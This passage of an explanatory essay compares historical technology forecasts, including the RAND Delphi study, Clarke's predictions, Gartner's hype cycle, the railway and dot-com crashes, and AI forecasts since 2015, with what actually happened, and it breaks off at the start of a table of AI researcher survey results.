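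Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected a much better result. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. They also printed a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, for which they would have accepted odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or chances of 17 to 83%, so they must have given the main list more than 83%. This counts against a milder reading that Muehlhauser considers, on which they meant only that most of the innovations had good odds, perhaps 65 to 90%. He concludes that they were hugely overconfident. He also points out that nobody asked other experts about the same innovations in 1967, so we can't tell how hard the list was.

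About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright's explanation was that computers had been getting steadily better and cheaper for years by 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. Commenting on the same book in *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay (1998) wrote that anyone who projected past progress in materials, transport and medicines forward from 1966 would have expected far more than happened, and would have underestimated only electronics. Extending past trends failed in most of these fields because progress slowed.

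A 2013 study by Fye and colleagues used a much stricter rule. According to *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), the study accepted a forecast only if the event came within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 2000 for 2020 would pass only if the technology appeared between 2014 and 2026. About 38% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead passed, but only 14% of those looking 11 years or more ahead. The study excluded forecasts with horizons above 20 years as outliers. Forecasts also failed if the technology came too early, so the 14% doesn't measure overpromising alone.

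Kott and Perconti found far higher accuracy in their own study. They searched for publications from 1990 to 2000 that described the military technology of 2020, and took 81 forecasts from five of them, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior scientists working for the US Army scored the forecasts they felt qualified to judge, from 0 for false to 1 for true, with partial credit in between. The average score was 0.76.

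Several of Kott and Perconti's choices raised that figure. They counted a technology if any developed country had built and tested a complete system, even if no army used it. It could also arrive at any time up to 2020, so a technology forecast in 2000 for 2020 that appeared in 2008 would have received full marks from them but failed under Fye's rule. They removed statements too vague to assess, so their judges avoided some of the difficulty that Albright's judges had. Other choices lowered the figure. They turned "this is possible if research goes well" into a flat prediction, and they published two years before the deadline. Kott and Perconti were the chief scientist and the director of the US Army Research Laboratory, which pays for long-term research, so they also had a professional interest in the answer.

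They give an even higher figure, 89%, for forecasts that pointed to a promising research direction where people had made real progress and were still investing. This standard is too generous to be useful, because fusion power would meet it.

Kott and Perconti, like Albright, found that forecasts about information technologies did best. Forecasts about sensors, communications, command systems and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but part of it is misleading. The lowest-scoring category, weapons that fire at visible targets, averaged 0.50, and four of its nine forecasts formed two opposing pairs. For example, one forecaster expected an aircraft to carry a laser that could destroy other aircraft, while another expected no laser weapons on aircraft or ground vehicles. At most one forecast in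 each pair could be right, which lowered the category's average regardless of what happened.

### Mars, fusion and intelligent machines in one survey

In 1963 and 1964 the RAND Corporation, a think tank in California, asked experts about all three technologies compared here. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, call their procedure the Delphi technique. To stop eloquent or eminent people from swaying the others, the experts never met as a group. They each answered a questionnaire, saw a summary of everyone's answers and the reasons for unusual ones, and then answered again. Of about 150 people invited, 82 took part, just over half of them RAND staff or consultants. Gordon (2016), in *The Delphi Method*, names the science fiction writers Arthur C. Clarke and Isaac Asimov among the participants.

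Six panels of experts answered questions over four rounds, with about 15 replies per panel in each round. For most events, Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each expert saw a 50% chance of the event happening, then took the median.

| Event | Median date | Outcome by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People land on Mars and return | Between 1984 and 1990 | Has not happened |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | Has not happened |
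| A machine understands standard IQ tests and scores above 150 | 1990 | Missed by more than 30 years |

The range for a Mars landing comes from its position in the survey's ordered list, between events expected by 1984 and one expected in 1990. In their sketch of the year 2000, Gordon and Helmer wrote that people would have landed on Mars and that fusion would be a new source of energy.

Scoring the IQ forecast takes some judgment. The machine had to answer questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams, and no machine could do this in 1990 or 2000. Language models of the 2020s can, and they have also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so I think machines have reached the level the panel had in mind. I would count this forecast as met, but very late, and the other two as still unmet.

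The experts gave fusion only an even chance by 1986, so missing that date is weak evidence against them. But Gordon and Helmer also asked three panels for the date by which they would be 90% confident, and it was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50% date. Applying that ratio to fusion gives 1964 + 1.8 × 22, or about 2004. The same calculation gives about 2011 for the intelligent machine and between 2000 and 2011 for Mars, and none of the three was achieved by then.

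The panel originally considered when computers would become the most significant intelligence on Earth, but the organisers replaced this question with the IQ test because it was clearer. Feedback between rounds seems to have made the machine forecast worse. In the third round, the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025, which includes the years when language models arrived. By the fourth round, the middle half had narrowed to between 1984 and 2000, which excludes those years.

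Gordon and Helmer warned readers not to treat the predictions as very reliable. Three years later, Helmer was bolder in *Prospects of Technological Progress* (Helmer, 1967), a paper for a conference in Tokyo. He wrote that people would "almost certainly" have landed on Mars by 2000. He thought it "very probable" that fusion would compete on price with other power sources and that highly intelligent machines would be working alongside scientists.

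These three events are also a selection, and the survey's forecasts look better as a whole. Looking back, Gordon lists oral contraceptives, organ transplants, central databanks and automated translation among the successes. His big misses include weather control, general immunisation against disease, fusion and Mars. However, Gordon was judging his own study, and he ignored whether the predicted dates were right. The science panel expected automated translators in the early 1970s, decades before they became good enough for everyday use.

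The survey also erred by underestimating population growth. Its population panel expected 5.1 billion people in 2000 and about 8 billion in 2100. The world's population passed 6 billion before the end of 2000. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020) put it at 7.8 billion, about 80 years ahead of the panel's forecast.

### Clarke's record and the argument over futurists

Arthur C. Clarke's best-known successful forecast was too cautious about timing. In a letter to the magazine *Wireless World* in February 1945, he suggested that satellites circling the Earth once a day could relay radio signals around the world, "perhaps half a century ahead". The first satellite to stay over a fixed point on the equator was launched 19 years later, in 1964. That year Clarke told BBC viewers that in perhaps fifty years people would be able to contact their friends anywhere on Earth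 without knowing where they were, and that a man could run his business from Bali as easily as from London. Mobile phones and the internet had made both possible by 2014.

In the same broadcast, Clarke suggested that people might breed apes as servants and that cities might lose their purpose as meeting places. In his 1962 book *Profiles of the Future*, he correctly predicted a Moon landing at around 1970, but he also predicted landings on other planets by about 1980, fusion power by about 1990 and colonies on the planets by 2000. His forecasts were most accurate on communications and least accurate on energy and travel beyond the Moon, which is broadly consistent with Albright's results.

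Writers disagree about whether a record like this is good. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, judged it favourably in a 2022 essay, *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine*. He had commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to collect predictions by Clarke, Asimov and fellow science fiction writer Robert Heinlein, and to mark them right, wrong or unclear. Excluding the unclear predictions, Clarke and Asimov each got a little under half right and Heinlein about a quarter. Karnofsky thought Asimov's results were quite impressive and Heinlein's poor, and saw no sign that long-range prediction was hopeless.

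Dan Luu, a software engineer and blogger, reached a much harsher verdict the same year. He mostly examined people known as futurists, and scored Ray Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%, Patrick Dixon's at 10% and the physicist Michio Kaku's at 3%. Several others had made predictions too vague to score. Kurzweil puts his own accuracy at 86%, so the result depends heavily on who does the grading. Luu also thought the grading behind Karnofsky's essay was too generous.

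Karnofsky and Luu mostly counted different people's predictions, and used different rules, so both could be right about their own samples. Scores also depend on whether unclear predictions are included. A writer with 40 right, 50 wrong and 30 unclear predictions scores 44% without the unclear ones and 33% with them. Even on Karnofsky's count, none of the three novelists was right more often than wrong. Whether just under half is a good result depends on how surprising the predictions were at the time, and neither count compares them with what other informed people then expected.

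### Forecasts that were too cautious

Experts have also badly underestimated technologies. In 1901, after disappointing glider tests, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903. Wilbur, who recounted his mistake in 1908, was probably expressing his mood more than a calculation, but hardly anyone at the time knew more about the problem.

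Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said in September 1933 that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He was right about the methods he knew, which used far more energy than they released, but he had no way to allow for a discovery that nobody had made. Chemists in Berlin found in December 1938 that uranium nuclei can split. A team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction in December 1942, and a reactor in Idaho generated electricity in 1951.

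Official projections of solar power are stronger evidence, because the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, published them regularly and repeatedly underestimated solar's growth. In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, and the agency projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016, 14 years early. The agency describes its projections as scenarios that depend on government policy, and some governments later did more for solar than it had assumed. But panels also became cheaper much faster than its scenarios assumed. Forecasters have also underestimated recent progress in AI.

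These three examples are famous because events proved them wrong, so they are as one-sided as a list of overpromises. To find out how often forecasters are too cautious, someone would have to list the important technologies that arrived and check whether anyone had predicted them. Kott and Perconti consider missing a technology as serious an error as falsely promising one, but they didn't count the misses. Gordon and Helmer accepted that their survey could not anticipate unexpected breakthroughs. The success rates in these studies therefore cover only technologies that somebody thought to forecast.

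## Do technologies really follow a hype cycle?

Most technologies don't follow the hype cycle, in which expectations surge, collapse and then recover to a realistic level. One count suggests that only about a fifth do. AI sceptics still use the idea to argue that a crash is due, and enthusiasts use it to argue that a crash would only be the usual stage before success. Both sides assume that publicity, investment and technical progress rise and fall together, but investors have sometimes lost most of their money on a technology that kept spreading.

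### Gartner's chart

The consultancy Gartner introduced its chart in 1995, and sells regular new editions to companies that are deciding when to adopt a technology. A single curve rises steeply, falls, and then climbs more slowly to a level stretch. Analysts mark each technology at some point along it. Gartner names five stages:

1. **Innovation Trigger:** A possible breakthrough attracts publicity, often before anyone has a usable product.
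2. **Peak of Inflated Expectations:** The press reports some successes, usually alongside many failures.
3. **Trough of Disillusionment:** Trials disappoint, interest fades and some suppliers go out of business.
4. **Slope of Enlightenment:** Companies work out where the technology is useful, and suppliers bring out improved versions.
5. **Plateau of Productivity:** Mainstream adoption takes off.

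Gartner has described the height of the hype cycle curve in different ways. Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, labelled the vertical axis "Visibility", roughly how much attention a technology gets. In *2026年代理型AI技术成熟度曲线* (2026), an edition about AI agents, Gartner says the axis "measures expectations". Attention can be high while expectations are low, as when newspapers cover a technology heavily because everyone expects it to fail.

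Linden and Fenn, who worked for Gartner, explain that its analysts agree on each technology's position on the hype cycle by consensus. These positions are judgments rather than direct measurements. The analysts judge a new technology mainly by the amount of hype, and give more weight to performance and adoption when they judge an older one. A technology can therefore move along the curve partly because the analysts have started using different criteria.

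The curve also has the same shape for every technology, so the chart has no place for one that rises steadily. Linden and Fenn allow exceptions in their text. "Fast-track" technologies such as text messaging skip the peak and the trough. "Phoenix" technologies, among which they included AI, keep cycling between enthusiasm and disillusionment. "Ghosts" work but never attract enough customers, and other technologies become extinct when a competitor replaces them. The full cycle can take from two years to two decades. These observations are sensible, but they make the model nearly impossible to refute, since AI would fit the standard cycle if it slumped and recovered, and would count as a phoenix if it slumped again.

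### How many technologies complete the cycle?

Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for evidence of the pattern in Gartner's records and found inconsistencies in its reports. Venture capitalist Michael Mullany did a similar exercise for *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). He found that some entries on the first chart, such as object-oriented programming, had become so common that nobody remarked on them, while "emergent computing" had vanished from public view. Speech recognition had looked almost ready in 1995 but took decades longer to mature.

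Mullany then reviewed all seventeen annual charts of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016 and concluded that the median technology "doesn't obey the Hype Cycle" (quoted in Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*). He says the pattern is popular because people think of technologies they use today, recall that the early publicity was excessive, and conclude that this is how technologies develop. This reasoning again selects on the outcome, but it favours technologies that succeeded.

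The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extended Mullany's work and estimated how often technologies follow the cycle. Perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies went from innovation to excitement, then to despondency, and finally to widespread use. Six in ten of those that fell into despondency did not recover. Cloud computing and social media became widely used without a general slump. Carbon nanotubes and 3D printers for the home went from excitement to disappointment and had not recovered.

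Together, the two estimates suggest that about half of all technologies never enter a trough, which is a normal stage in the model. Out of 100 technologies, 20 complete the cycle. If these 20 are the four in ten that recover from a trough, then about 50 entered one.

These numbers are rough. The Economist's count relies on Gartner analysts' judgments about where each technology sits in the cycle, and it covers only technologies fashionable enough for Gartner to list. It also doesn't separate technologies that have failed from those that are developing slowly. Neural networks, for example, spent decades out of fashion before they became the basis of today's AI. Even so, an estimated recovery rate of about 40% for technologies in the trough is a good reason not to treat a slump as a sign of later success.

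### Attention, investment and capability

The phrase "hype cycle" merges attention (how much the public and the press talk about a technology), investment (how much money people put into it) and capability (what it can do). People can track each of these separately. Attention can collapse because journalists have moved on, and investment can collapse because interest rates rise, without any decline in capability. Adoption, or how widely people use a technology, is a fourth measure, and it can grow for years after capability stops improving.

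Britain's railway mania of the 1840s shows how far investors' fortunes can diverge from the spread of a technology. Railway share prices more than doubled between 1843 and the autumn of 1845, by which time promoters had submitted 562 new schemes to Parliament, according to Quinn and Turner (2020), in *Democratising Speculation*. Then prices collapsed. Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, gives a share index that stood at 167.9 in mid-1845 and had lost 64% of its value by the close of 1849. Over the same period the length of railway in service more than doubled:

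| Year | Miles in service | Revenue per mile | Approximate total revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1844 | 2,240 | £3,280 | £7.3 million |
| 1845 | 2,536 | £3,470 | £8.8 million |
| 1847 | 3,945 | £2,870 | £11.3 million |
| 1849 | 5,996 | £2,100 | £12.6 million |
| 1851 | 6,890 | £2,220 | £15.3 million |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Railways as a whole earned about twice as much in 1851 as in 1844, but they covered three times as many miles, so they earned less per mile.

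Promoters had told investors that a new railway line would cost about £20,000 a mile to build and bring in £2,000 a mile each year, or 10% of the cost. Construction actually cost 50 to 100% more than promised, and the new lines mostly brought in £1,000 to £1,500 a mile each year, or 2.5% to 5% of the cost, before paying for coal, staff or repairs. Odlyzko finds that accounting fraud, which people often blame for the disaster, hid the poor returns for a while but didn't cause them. The promoters were right that trains would run and passengers would pay, but they greatly overestimated the profit.

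Railways also had more than one boom. Odlyzko told Harford (2025, *Are bubbles good, actually?*) that the mania of the 1830s eventually rewarded investors who held on, while the one in the 1860s was a disaster for investors. William Quinn, a bubble historian, told Harford that funding railways through a bubble left Britain with a very inefficient network, which has caused problems ever since. This qualifies the use of railways as proof that a bubble leaves something useful behind.

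The dot-com crash followed a similar course. The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 78%, from a peak of 5,048.62 on March 10, 2000, to 1,114.11 on October 9, 2002. AP's *Nasdaq reaches for dot com peak* (2013) reported that the index was still 20% below its peak in December 2013. The Economist counts 135 big internet companies that failed after the crash. Yet the share of American adults who used the internet rose from 52% in 2000 to 59% in 2002 and 68% in 2005, according to the Pew Research Center. In the 1990s some futurologists had expected everyone to do all their shopping online within a couple of years. They were wrong about the date, but it would have been a bigger mistake to take the crash as proof that the internet had failed.

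Historians remember these two crashes partly because the technology later succeeded, so these cases aren't evidence of how often technologies recover from a crash. The expert systems business, by contrast, never recovered from its collapse in the late 1980s.

### Where is AI on the curve?

In August 2024 Gartner placed generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, past the peak of the hype cycle and heading into the trough, according to BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024). There were signs of disappointment at the time. Shares in the Western companies leading AI development had fallen 10% from their July peak, and The Economist cited official figures showing that only 5.1% of American companies used AI to produce goods and services, down from 5.4% earlier that year.

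By late 2026, though, capital investment by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had nearly tripled, and a mathematician at Anthropic had used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Some corporate customers may well have been disillusioned with the products they had bought, but the chart was wrong as a forecast of both investment and capability.

Gartner's recent placements are hard to reconcile with its definitions. In May 2026 it assessed 30 generative AI technologies and found that none had reached the plateau. Yet more than half of the target market had adopted foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products (Digital Today). Linden and Fenn had put the start of the plateau at about 30% adoption, a threshold foundation models would already have passed. Gartner may now require stronger proof of lasting benefits, which would be reasonable,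 but then positions on the 2026 chart can't be compared directly with those on the 2003 chart.

Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* places AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, at the peak of the cycle. Only 17% of the organisations it surveyed had deployed them, while more than 60% expected to do so within two years. Gartner (2026) also expects companies to cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or poor control of risks. Cancellations on that scale would seriously disappoint suppliers, but they would be weaker evidence about what agents can do, since a company can drop an agent that works because a cheaper one has come out or because nobody has decided who is responsible for its mistakes.

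AI's financial risk is easier to describe than its position on the hype curve. On October 14, Gartner (2026) estimated that the owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover their announced capital spending, their financing costs and a 12% return. If spending continues at its current pace, more than $3.5 trillion of it could be exposed to impairment by the end of 2030, meaning that companies would have to lower the value of assets in their accounts. That doesn't mean Gartner expects the whole amount to be lost, and an owner who earns 8% instead of 12% misses the target without losing money. Still, Victorian investors got the same kind of calculation wrong. AI companies may build everything they have planned, and customers may use it heavily, without paying enough to justify the cost.

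Odlyzko thinks the comparison with railways is too favourable to AI. People in the 1840s understood how railways worked and what they were for, he told Harford, whereas with generative AI "we are losing contact with reality". He is right that the range of possible outcomes is wider for AI. Railway investors could be wrong about costs and passenger numbers, but AI investors are also betting on what future models will be able to do. An AI crash could therefore result from misjudging the technology itself, as well as from building too much.

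### What would a crash show about superintelligence?

A fall in AI investment would show that investors expected less profit or had become less willing to wait for it. Investment could fall because models had stopped improving, which would be important evidence against forecasts of superintelligence in the near future. It could also fall because interest rates had risen or competition had forced AI companies to cut their prices.

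Price competition is a serious possibility, because innovators usually keep little of the value they create. Harford cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that American companies captured 3.7% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers. If the benefits of AI are divided similarly, its investors could be ruined even if the technology is enormously useful.

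How much a crash in AI share prices should change someone's mind about superintelligence depends on how much more likely a crash is if superintelligence is far off than if it is near. Someone might give superintelligence by 2035 a 50% chance, and think a crash before then has a 40% chance if superintelligence is coming by 2035 and a 60% chance if it isn't. A crash should then lower their estimate from 50% to 40%. They should lower it much further if they learned that investors had pulled out because a new generation of far more expensive models was no better than the last. But they could learn that the models were no better by testing them, without waiting for share prices to fall.

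Booming investment is also weak evidence that AI forecasts will come true. According to Odlyzko, investment in the railway manias of the 1840s and 1860s was worth 15 to 20% of GDP, and most of those investors had misjudged their returns. Large spending on AI shows that investors expect something valuable, but that may be far short of superintelligence.

A crash, whatever its cause, could still delay superintelligence. AI companies use huge numbers of chips to train models and test new ideas, so with less money they would run fewer and smaller experiments. Suppose an advance needs 27 times as much computing power as a company has today. If the company triples its computing power every year, it gets there in three years. If a shortage of money cuts that growth to 50% a year, it takes a little over eight years. Better algorithms could shorten either wait, but researchers also need computing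 power to find and test them.

After a crash, the data centres would still be there, and bankrupt owners might sell or rent them cheaply. The internet benefited in a similar way, because the fibre-optic cable that telecoms companies laid during the boom carried traffic for years afterwards. AI chips go out of date much faster than cable or railway track, so a cheap surplus would help researchers for a shorter time. A crash also wouldn't stop all research, just as the slump after expert systems didn't stop work on neural networks.

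The length of the delay would depend partly on who had lent the money. Quinn takes some comfort in the limited damage a bubble does when banks stay out of it, as they did in the 1840s. Odlyzko notes that individual investors funded almost all of that mania. Their losses therefore didn't bring down the lenders that other businesses relied on. If banks and bond funds take heavy losses on data centres, they will have less to lend to anyone, including AI companies whose products are selling well.

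Most forecasts of superintelligence within a few years assume that spending on computing power will keep growing. If spending stopped growing and the forecast date passed without superintelligence, it would be unclear from the missed date alone whether the forecasters had misjudged the technology or only the funding. The same uncertainty applies to the dates American fusion planners set in 1976, because Congress never funded the programme they depended on.

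## How have forecasts about AI fared since 2015?

Since 2015, forecasts have usually given dates that were too early for driverless cars, the replacement of radiologists and a machine smarter than any person, but have usually underestimated AI's test scores, its mathematical discoveries and the revenue of AI companies, sometimes by a wide margin. AI researchers also expect human-level AI sooner than they did in 2016, while the forecast dates for fusion power and crewed Mars missions have mostly moved later.

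### Driverless cars

In 2017, executives of car and technology companies were promising that cars would soon drive themselves. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) lists 20 of these promises in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. Eighteen were due by 2025, and by his count none of those has come true. Brooks counts a car as self-driving only if nobody helps it remotely, so most passengers would probably judge the promises less strictly. But even by a looser standard they were years late, and the self-driving family car that people originally had in mind has not arrived.

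Elon Musk made some of the boldest promises, on behalf of his car company Tesla:

| Statement | Promise | Date named | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" | In about two years | Missed |
| October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Missed |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Missed |
| October 2025 | 500 robotaxis in Austin | End of 2025 | Musk cut the target to about 60 a month later |
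| 2025 | Robotaxis in Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston | End of 2025 | In none of these cities by then, according to Brooks |

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in 2025, five years after the date Musk had given for a million cars. The service had about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front to step in if something went wrong. Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, in the summer of 2026, that every Tesla robotaxi still had a person inside or in a car following behind.

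Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has come much closer to the original idea. At the end of 2025 it was carrying paying passengers in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta with nobody at the wheel. An August 2025 estimate put its fleet there at about 1,800 cars. Waymo planned to add five more cities in 2026, and Brooks, who is no enthusiast, expected it to succeed. But in May 2026 Waymo stopped driving on freeways after several safety incidents, and on July 4 its cars contributed to a traffic jam that lasted for hours on the north side of San Francisco.

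Waymo also kept its more modest promises to open in Austin and Atlanta in 2025. A company that already runs a service in three cities knows most of what it needs to open in a fourth, whereas the executives who made forecasts in 2017 were guessing how long an unsolved problem would take.

Forecasters still expect rapid growth. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the median member of a panel of AI experts expected driverless cars to make 20% of American rideshare trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024. The public expected 12%. To reach 20%, the share would have to roughly double every year for six years. Doubling the number of cities served in 2026 is consistent with that pace, but the number of trips is a better measure because a company can open in a city with very few cars.

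### Radiologists and programmers

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that within five years neural networks would do better than radiologists, though he added that it might take ten.

Hospitals were still hiring radiologists five years later, and they still are. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed more than 400 in 2025, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a fair defence of his forecast about reading scans, which software now does well for many conditions, but not of his career advice. Radiologists also carry out procedures, advise other doctors and take responsibility for a diagnosis,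 so a program can beat them at reading a scan without replacing them. Students who followed Hinton's advice would have left a profession that was short of staff.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions the previous month. The forecast therefore came true at Anthropic at most about a year late. But Amodei had not limited it to his own company. Anthropic's programmers have unusual access to AI and strong reasons to use it, so the figure for the whole software industry could be much lower.

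AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a public tracker, marks the forecasts by Hinton and Amodei as missed. By September 2026 it had settled 5 of the 11 forecasts it lists. The only hit was the forecast of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The other two misses were forecasts by Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and by Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year.

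The 20% success rate is weak evidence about AI forecasts in general, because the tracker covers only five predictions, deliberately chosen from the most attention-grabbing public ones. It also gives the same score to a forecast that came true about a year late at one company and one that experience in hospitals has contradicted for a decade.

### Musk's dates for a machine smarter than any person

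Musk has named dates for very capable AI several times:

| Statement | Claim | Date named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans | In less than five years, so by mid-2025 |
| May 2022 | AGI, which he did not define | By 2029; he would be "surprised" otherwise |
| March 2024 | AI probably smarter than any single human | 2025 |
| January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | Possibly 2026, and no later than 2027 |

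The predicted date slipped by one year between 2024 and 2026, a slippage rate of 0.5. The rate is only about 0.2 when measured from 2020, and it was −2 between 2022 and 2024, when the date moved four years closer. These dates have slipped more slowly than his dates for Mars, and each was so near that it soon passed.

With a few weeks of 2026 left, AI has outdone every human at some kinds of mathematics, but it does not match competent professionals across ordinary work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. That is very rapid improvement, but more than half the projects still fell below a professional standard. Musk's forecast runs to 2027, so it cannot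 be judged yet.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a leading critic of AI hype, twice offered to bet against Musk, who accepted neither bet. In 2022 Marcus offered $100,000 that there would be no AGI by 2029. Musk would win if AI could do three of five things: follow a film, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write a long program without bugs from a plain description, and turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. In 2024 Marcus offered $1 million against the claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

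Marcus would have won the second one. The first looks much less safe for him now than it did in 2022, because an AI that can write a checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis should be able to pass the last test. He also misjudged progress in mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted the kind of progress that followed, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

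### Progress that beat the forecasts

Schmidt was unusual. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), who writes about AI timelines, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Todd found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, a listener should have expected it in 6 to 18 months. Amodei's forecast about code just fits this rule, since its outer limit was six months and Anthropic's figure came 18 months after he spoke.

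The clearest forecasting error was on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. In August 2025, Todd forecast that the best AI would solve 32% of them by the end of 2026, more than most other forecasters expected. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd had not expected a score like that until about 2030.

Other forecasts fell short in the same way:

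| Measure | Forecast | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |

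The last row is the most surprising. Many readers considered *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, wildly aggressive. Yet it projected that the leading company would earn little more than half of what Anthropic was earning by that month. Todd cites the *AI 2027* team's own estimate that AI has moved at 70 to 90% of the speed in the scenario.

Todd blames part of his error on underrating small early gains in test scores, when a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Suppose a model's score rises from 5% to 10% in six months. Someone who adds another five points every half-year will expect 20% a year later, but if the score is doubling every half-year, it will reach 40%.

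Several of these misses share a cause. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, and Todd often put his forecast halfway between the faster trend and the slower one. The faster trend continued, so one wrong guess about the pace made several forecasts too low. Counting them separately overstates how biased forecasters are. Todd also chose which forecasts to score, and they covered a period when AI was speeding up. A similar review of car executives' forecasts from 2017 to 2020 would have found the opposite error.

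Forecasters were already underestimating AI before 2025. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how AI would score on a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the best model scored about 50%. The tournament whose forecasters saw so little chance of an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 took place in 2022.

Forecasters who follow AI closely have done better on tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, reviewed a survey in which 421 people made predictions for the end of 2025. Most had heard of it through the newsletter or social media posts of the AI Digest, which ran it. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so they were much more bullish than the general public. Some of them answered after OpenAI had announced a stronger model, o3, which raised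 two of the starting scores:

| Measure | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = human experts) | 0.60 to 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, faults in real software | 55% (71.7% with o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
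| FrontierMath | 2% (24% with o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The group's forecasts were almost exactly right on two of the five tests, too low on two others and too high on SWE-bench Verified. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the next year's scores no more accurately than people who expected them later.

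The revenue forecast was far too low, even though this group was bullish, partly because it started from an out-of-date figure. The companies' annualised revenue at the end of 2024 was closer to $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected it to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion, but it grew almost fivefold.

A later survey shows how quickly a forecast can go out of date. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks they can complete, using the time a skilled person would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The median AI expert expected the longest tasks AI could finish with 80% reliability to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year. Superforecasters gave 3.5 hours and the public 3. By Todd's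 account, AI had reached three hours in April. The experts' year-end forecast had thus nearly come true before the survey closed, because a stronger model existed that METR had not yet added to its results.

### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts has repeatedly asked people who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will match humans. It asks about two things. The first is high-level machine intelligence, when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second is full automation of labour, when people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers can. The table gives the year by which the researchers as a group saw a 50% chance of each, if science continues without disruption:

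| Survey | Respondents | High-level machine intelligence | Slippage rate | Full automation of labour | Slippage rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | | About 2136 | |
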